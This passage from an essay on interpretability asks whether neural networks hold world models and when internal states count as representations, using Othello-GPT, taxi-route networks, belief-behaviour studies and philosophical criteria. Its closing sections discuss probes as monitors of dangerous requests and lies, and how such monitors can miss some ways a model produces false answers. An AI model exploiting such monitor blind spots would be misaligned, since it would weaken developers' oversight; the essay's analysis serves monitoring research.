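Training on Othello didn't improve the network's results on either measure. The trained network was particularly likely to give two boards the same label if they allowed the same next moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that the network keeps only enough information about the board to work out which moves are legal.

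That seems to conflict with the almost perfect accuracy of probes that read every square of Othello-GPT's board, and with some of Vafa and colleagues' own results. When they trained the networks to predict which colour had more discs, the one already trained on Othello was right 96% of the time and the one without earlier training 75%. The number of legal moves wouldn't be enough for that task, so the network already trained on Othello must have had information about the discs that made the task easier to learn.

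These results are compatible if the network stores the board along with other things, such as which discs have just changed colour. Further training on 100 random labels could make the network rely on any of these, so two games that led to the same board might get different labels. Grouping by legal moves doesn't rule out a full map either. In the Manhattan network, intersections with the same legal turns have similar activations, but Beckmann and colleagues could still tell nearly all of them apart. They found that the grouping even helped, because a network that confuses two intersections with the same legal turns will still take a legal turn.

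### One number and sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) applies the behavioural approach to belief. If a language model believes to some degree that a patient has kidney disease, the strength of that belief should show in everything the model says and decides about the patient. Smolin and Wilder therefore ask whether a single number for each case can predict a model's answers to 16 prompts, much as Miller used a single variable, thirst, to connect several treatments and measures.

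They used 500 cases in each of three areas. The models judged whether patients had kidney disease, whether a player in the game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social-science experiment would give the higher result. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, in different formats, and the other 13 asked for a yes-or-no decision. Twelve of those decisions came in matched sets of three, such as:

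- act if the probability is above one third
- act, given that missing a real case is twice as bad as a false alarm
- accept a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't

In all three, anyone who simply maximises the expected result should act when the probability is above one third. The other sets used thresholds of 20%, 10% and 5%.

Smolin and Wilder write z for the number behind a model's answers, which lies between 0 and 1. For each decision, they assume that

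log-odds of acting = a + b × log-odds of z

The log-odds of a probability p is the logarithm of p ÷ (1 − p), and a and b are constants fitted for each prompt. They require b to be positive, so a higher z always makes the action more likely. Without a restriction like this, one number could encode any behaviour. They fitted the constants on some cases. On new cases, they estimated z from the answers about probability and used it to predict the decisions. They also estimated z from the decisions and used it to predict the answers about probability.

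They scored the predictions with the AUC, as in the probing studies. For example, if the model orders a kidney test for two patients, with predictions of 0.9 and 0.6, and not for two others, with predictions of 0.7 and 0.2, the tested patient has the higher prediction in three of the four possible pairs of a tested and an untested patient, so the AUC is 0.75. They used a similar measure for answers with more than two values.

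One hidden number per case predicted the most capable models' decisions with an AUC above 0.90, but the predictions were much worse for weaker models. The number still predicted the most capable models' decisions when Smolin and Wilder fitted the constants on two kinds of prompt and tested on the third, or fitted them in two areas and tested in the third. Allowing two hidden numbers per case made no detectable difference.

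A high AUC shows only that the predictions put the cases in the right order. A model could act at 60% when the prompt said 20% and still have an AUC of 1. The hidden number, z, might also track something like how ill the patient sounds, which need not be a probability. Smolin and Wilder therefore checked the value of z at which each model began to act. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of three models they compared, this value was close to the instructed threshold however the prompt described the choice, as it should be if z works as a probability. Weaker models often needed a higher value to act when the prompt described the choice as a bet.

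The estimate also depends partly on what the model has just written. Smolin and Wilder had two models write out their reasoning about a case several times, giving a probability after each. About half of the variation in the probabilities for the same case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. It may make more sense to attribute a belief to a model in the middle of a particular conversation than to the model alone.

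### Different mechanisms, same answers

Roitblat (2024), in *An Essay Concerning Machine Understanding*, describes two people who pass the bar exam, one by studying law and the other by memorising the answers. Their answers are identical, but only the first knows the law. Roitblat warns that inferring a mental process from success on a test is a fallacy, because the success may have another cause. He also warns against turning the signs of understanding into an operational definition of it.

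A behaviourist can easily answer the example by giving both lawyers a new case. This is why Vafa and colleagues test unfamiliar routes and Smolin and Wilder test unfamiliar prompts. Memorising is also impossible once there are enough cases. Even in the town with eight intersections, a taxi has at least two choices at every corner, so there are more than 10³⁰ routes of 100 moves, too many for any network to store.

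Still, behavioural tests cannot distinguish two systems that give the same output for every input. The network that adds three digits in one step and a network that adds the first two and then the third give the same answers to all 1,000 questions. Smolin and Wilder's results have the same limit. The model might form one estimate of the patient's risk and use it for every kind of decision, or it might have learned a separate method for each kind, whose answers happen to agree. To find out, a researcher would have to change the supposed estimate inside the model and see whether all 16 answers changed together.

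If a network allows different continuations after two routes, its activations after those routes must differ, because the same activations followed by the same moves would give the same output. The distinction test can therefore show that a network has information about where the taxi is and uses it. A good compression score shows less about the network's internal states, because the network might have two different states for one corner, depending on how the taxi got there, and still allow the same turns from both.

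*General agents contain world models* (2025) proves mathematically that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, an observer can extract a model of its surroundings from how it acts for each goal. The more complex the goals and the better the agent does, the more accurate this model must be. This shows that the information is somewhere in the agent, but not that the agent has a separate map that it consults.

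### If the aim is prediction

Smolin and Wilder don't try to settle whether a belief requires a particular kind of internal state. Some philosophers think it doesn't. In their view, a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when we can predict its actions well enough by assuming that it has them and is rational. People who reject this view can still use the predictions. A hospital that wants to know whether a model will order a test for a patient has little reason to care whether the model made one estimate or several. Smolin and Wilder add that behavioural work shows interpretability researchers what to look for inside a model.

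This is a good reply for situations like the ones already tested, but it is weaker for new ones, where two mechanisms that have always produced the same behaviour may begin to produce different behaviour. The random-walk taxi network performed almost perfectly on ordinary rides. Beckmann and colleagues' account of how it tracks its location explains why it is likely to fail after 60 or more moves if the destination is still at least 20 moves away. Such positions made up 0.1% of those in ordinary rides but 5.4% in the harder test. A purely behavioural test could have found the same pattern, but only if it included rides that long.

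## Must a state be used to count as a representation?

The thermometer in the clock-heated room carries information about the temperature, but the heating doesn't depend on its reading. Some philosophers think carrying information is enough for a state like this inside a network to count as a representation, while others think the system must use the state. They also disagree about whether a representation must be capable of being wrong.

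### Information, use and error

In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) proposes that activations represent a property during a task if they meet three criteria: they carry information about the property, the network uses that information to do the task, and they could at least in principle misrepresent the property. A probe can find the ends of phrases in BERT's last layer, but BERT predicts words just as well after researchers erase this information. By Harding's second criterion, the layer doesn't seem to represent the ends of phrases for that task.

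The third criterion matters because a state that merely carries information can't be wrong. Baker and colleagues illustrate this with people who see a face in an electrical outlet. If some brain cells respond in the same way to faces and outlets, their activity reliably indicates "a face or an outlet", which is true in both cases. An observer can call the response to an outlet an error only by assuming that the cells have a function, such as finding other people. Researchers often need to explain errors. For example, Beckmann and colleagues' taxi network took some impossible turns because its activations represented the taxi as being at the wrong intersection. This explanation makes sense only if activations can misrepresent the taxi's location.

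Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, does not include this criterion but sets more detailed conditions on use. A state represents a feature, in this view, if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state is part of the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in circumstances don't disrupt it. Yetman claims the four conditions are together sufficient but stays neutral about whether each is necessary.

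Yetman's main example is a street map of Toronto. Its owner could soak up spilled milk with it, but wouldn't then be using what it shows about the streets. The map also carries information about which inks the printer had in stock, but it doesn't represent the inks, because the owner doesn't use it for anything to do with ink. Without some condition on use, nearly everything would represent something, since nearly everything carries information about something else.

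Yetman leaves out misrepresentation because accurate representations don't always lead to success, or inaccurate ones to failure. A driver who always holds an accurate map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and a driver who stays on the highways will do well with a map that has every other street wrong. But Harding's criterion requires only that error be possible, not that it cause failure, and the map with the wrong streets meets it. Yetman makes a better objection in a footnote. People can only know what is true, so knowledge can't misrepresent, yet it is presumably a kind of representation. Harding could reply that the same brain state would have been a false belief if the facts had been different.

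Yetman also objects that Harding ties representation to a single task. If people have a map of Toronto, it should help explain how they get from any point in the city to any other, not only from Union Station to the Eaton Centre. That is a good reason to want general claims, but experiments can only test particular tasks. Tehenan and colleagues could make a model answer "above", but this didn't show whether the same intervention would change the model's answer about which object is lower.

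Yetman admits that whether behaviour counts as robust also depends on the task. For example, BERT tends to judge that one sentence follows from another if all of its words appear in the other. This shortcut works on some common test sets and fails on others. Followers of either philosopher should therefore report the tasks on which a state made a difference.

A probe can read information from a network that the network itself can't exploit. In the network that adds three digits, even the simplest probe can read i + j from the first hidden value, but the network's output gives that value a weight of zero. The network could learn to use the value with more training, but it can't use it as it stands. Yetman is therefore too generous to probes when he argues that if a simple probe can exploit information, the network can too, much as an adult can surely follow the clues in a scavenger hunt if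 a child can. Elsewhere he says that testing for exploitability will probably involve altering the state, which is a better test.

### What other theories would accept

Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, take the requirement that a representation be used from the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who held in 1975 that genuine representations must have causal powers. They point out that even if Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board, a probe might read the same facts from other activations that the model doesn't use.

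Causal power is one of five conditions for representation that Goldstein and Levinstein collect from different theories. The others are that a state carries information, that it takes part in something like ordinary reasoning, that its structure mirrors the structure of what it represents, and that it arose through a process of selection such as evolution. Goldstein and Levinstein don't have to decide which theory is right, because they argue that language models satisfy all five conditions.

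That strategy doesn't help with inert states, because the theories conflict on whether they are representations. An inert state would count as one under a theory that requires only information. It would also count under a theory that requires only matching structure, if the activations for words on a grid resembled the grid, as they did to some extent in Lepori and colleagues' models. Fodor's condition would exclude the inert state in both cases.

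A theory based on selection is harder to apply because it depends on a state's history. Toads have cells that fire in response to small, dark, moving objects. On this theory, the cells represent those objects because toads that had them were better at catching flies. Goldstein and Levinstein treat a network's training as a similar process of selection. If they are right, past use seems to matter more than present use. A state that reduced errors early in training might still represent something after the network had learned a better method and no longer depended on it. Researchers couldn't establish this by testing only the finished network. They would also need to know how training had shaped the state.

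### A world model that does nothing

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, Kenneth Li, Fernanda Viégas and Martin Wattenberg treat use as a separate property that a world model may or may not have. By their definition, a network contains a world model if a simple function of its activations gives the same result as a simple function of the world:

g(activations) = φ(world)

In Othello, φ gives the contents of each square and g can be a linear probe. The equation doesn't mention the network's output, so a network can contain a world model that it never uses. Correct output isn't enough to establish a world model, either. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe by looking up the moves in a table, but Li, Viégas and Wattenberg wouldn't say it had a model of the game.

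They add two conditions to exclude trivial cases. A world model is "learned" if no equally simple function of the raw input would give the same result, and "emergent" if no simple function of the output would. Some geography can be recovered just from which words occur together, so they think it would take more work to show that the representations of places Gurnee and Tegmark found in Llama-2 were learned in this sense.

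Finally, a world model is "causal" if it determines some aspect of the output:

aspect of the output = φ₂(g(activations))

In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. When the researchers fixed the neuron's value at zero, the network wrote negative continuations, and when they fixed it at one, it wrote positive ones. The neuron determined the tone of the text but generally not the next character.

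Small networks show how these conditions can come apart. In this table, only linear functions count as simple.

| What the hidden value holds | Learned? | Emergent? | Causal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| i + j, in the network that adds three digits | No | Yes | No |
| i + j + k, in the same network | No | No | Yes |
| Whether two inputs, each 0 or 1, differ, in a network that outputs only the first input | Yes | Yes | No |

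The first two values aren't learned, because each is already a weighted sum of the inputs. The network in the last row has computed a value that no linear function could get from its input or its output, but its output doesn't depend on that value. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg would say this network contains a world model. They still care about causality, because an unused world model doesn't help explain the network and gives researchers no way to control it.

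### Several meanings of one word

Baker and colleagues would allow researchers to call a state a representation at any of three levels: when it carries information, when the system could use that information, or when the system does use it. They say that later levels are "not necessarily more correct" than earlier ones. Each level suits different research. A study of usable information can explain how a system might do a task, while a study of use can explain how the system actually does it.

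At a conference in 2024, visitors to a poster reported whether they thought about representations in terms of information, usability or use, and which of these levels they applied in their publications. Some thought in terms of use but published in terms of usability, or thought in terms of usability but published in terms of information. Nobody reported the reverse. The poll was small and informal, but it suggests that some researchers believe more about representations than they think they can demonstrate.

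Wu (2026) uses a stricter notion in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, which asks how physical systems first come to have representations. For that purpose, Wu requires that a system's operations be sensitive to what a state is about. The state must also be able to misrepresent, and misrepresenting must count as a failure for the system itself, not only for an observer. Wu accepts that weaker notions may be legitimate elsewhere.

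Using the word this loosely seems fine, since forbidding a neuroscientist to say that the retina represents a cat would achieve little. It becomes a problem when a researcher establishes a representation only in the weak sense and then uses it to explain behaviour. For example, "the layer represents the board" sounds like an explanation of the network's moves, even if the only evidence is that a probe can decode the board from the layer.

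### Probes and intervening variables

These papers draw mainly on philosophy of mind, neuroscience and machine learning, and they don't make the following comparison with Tolman. Tolman connected demand both to the feeding schedule and to the turns the rat made. A probe result connects activations only to the network's input, which is much like the feeding schedule. In Othello, the input is the list of moves, which determines the board. The probe's accuracy doesn't depend on which move the network predicts. A probe result therefore has only one of the two anchors that Hull required, like a definition of demand by hours without food alone.

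A researcher with a probe has one advantage over Tolman. Tolman couldn't measure a rat's demand separately from the schedule and the turns, so sceptics could doubt that the rat contained anything corresponding to it. The researcher can measure a network's activations directly, so the only doubt is about what they do.

A researcher might try to supply the second anchor by recording the network's output for many inputs and showing that it varies with the state. Tolman's evidence was of this kind. He never altered a rat's demand directly, but changed how long it had gone without food and recorded which way it turned. For a network, this isn't enough to show use. Suppose the third digit is always 0 in the network that adds three digits:

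first hidden value = i + j

output = i + j + 0

The output now equals the first hidden value for every input, so knowing that value is enough to predict the output perfectly. The value also meets the requirements for an intervening variable, because it depends on the conditions and the behaviour follows from it. Yet its weight is still zero, so it has no effect on the output. This example shows why Li, Viégas and Wattenberg recommend testing their causal equation on activations that ordinary inputs don't produce, since on ordinary inputs the equation holds for this value too.

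This is a smaller problem for Tolman. If MacCorquodale and Meehl were right, a claim about demand is true as long as the laws connecting feeding schedules with turns hold, whatever is happening inside the rat. But a researcher who says that a network uses certain activations to select its moves is making a claim about a mechanism, as O'Keefe and Nadel did about the hippocampus. Such a claim can be false even if all the laws connecting the network's inputs with its moves hold.

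Researchers can still learn something about use by changing only the conditions. Baker and colleagues describe studies in which frogs reportedly hunted cardboard cutouts the same way they hunt worms, though the cutouts shared only the worms' general shape and movement. If so, the frogs' hunting probably doesn't depend on the features the cutouts lack. This narrows down which information the frogs use, but several states in a frog's brain may carry information about shape and movement, and the studies don't show which of them guides the hunt.

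### Knowledge waiting for a use

Blodgett's rats are a reason not to make the demand for use too strict. On the fifth day, a rat in the last group hadn't yet found food in the maze and was still making many errors. If an experimenter could have erased what it had learned about the maze that day, its behavior would probably have changed little, and the experimenter might have called the knowledge inert. The same erasure should have had a large effect once the rat had found food and begun to run the maze well.

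The experimenter would have been right that the knowledge was inert on the fifth day, but wrong to conclude that it could never guide the rat. Researchers who report that a state is inert should therefore specify the task and the conditions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg similarly allow for "local" world models, which explain a network's output only for some kinds of input. They think such models may be the best researchers can hope for in general-purpose systems.

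Baker and colleagues describe a slower case, in which someone memorises the sound of a foreign phrase without knowing what it means. At first the memory doesn't help them understand or answer anyone, but it does once they learn the language. Baker and colleagues conclude that strictly requiring a state to be used excludes states that matter for learning, and that researchers studying such states should ask whether they are usable.

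Blodgett's rats needed only a reason to use what they knew, whereas the language learner needs new abilities. A new prompt can give a network something like a reason without changing its weights, and Matsutani and colleagues found some evidence that including solved problems in a prompt makes models rely more on their maps. But the adding network would need more training to use its first hidden value, because no input can make it do so. Anyone can check this by reading the weights of such a small network. In a large language model, researchers usually know only that a state had no effect with the inputs they tried.

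Use can also be internal. Baker and colleagues count a state as used if it affects memory, even if it does not yet affect behaviour. By that standard, a rat in the empty maze may already have been using its sense of where it was to store the layout, although it was not yet using the stored layout itself.

Defenders of an unused representation can always say that it will be used later. Hull's defenders had a similar excuse when they could count almost anything at the end of a run as a reward. The claim that a state is latent becomes testable when a defender names a change that should bring the state into use, such as the introduction of food in the maze experiments.

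### Detection and explanation

Whether researchers need evidence that a system uses a state depends on their goal. Someone building a device that lets a patient move a robotic arm needs brain activity from which a computer can read the intended movement. Baker and colleagues point out that activity that doesn't drive any muscles could be ideal. They also mention login systems that recognise people by their brain waves, whatever those waves do in the brain. In both cases, a computer outside the brain uses the information. Similarly, a probe that warns engineers about dangerous requests only has to be accurate enough on the requests the model will receive.

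Explaining the network's behaviour requires more than an accurate probe. The probe on the adding network's first hidden value detects i + j very well, but anyone who inferred from this that the output depends on that value would explain the network wrongly and mispredict the effect of editing the value.

People who build detectors still can't ignore causal use altogether, because a detector that works under one set of conditions may fail under another. Yetman describes work by Levinstein and Herrmann, who trained probes on a LLaMA model's activations for six sets of true and false statements. The probes were between 72% and 97% accurate, but on negated versions of the statements their accuracy fell sharply, and some did worse than chance. Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably learned something that only correlated with truth in the original statements. Yetman replies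 that such a probe has still found information about truth, at least indirectly. That is correct for the original statements, but a developer who relied on the probe to catch lies would be misled by the negated ones.

Knowing that a system uses a state can help predict when a detector will fail. In the clock-heated room, a warm thermometer reading in winter is a fairly good sign that the radiator has been on. In July the reading is useless for this purpose because the weather keeps the room warm all day. If a thermostat controls the radiator instead, a reading above twenty degrees means that the radiator is off in both seasons, because the reading turns it off.

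But even a detector based on a state that the system uses can miss cases. If the owner adds a timer that also turns the radiator off at night, the thermostat works as before, but anyone who assumes that the radiator is on whenever the reading is low will be wrong every cold night. Similarly, a language model might have several ways of producing a false answer, and a probe may monitor only one of them. Developers therefore have to retest a detector when the model or its inputs change, even if they have shown that the model uses the state the detector reads.
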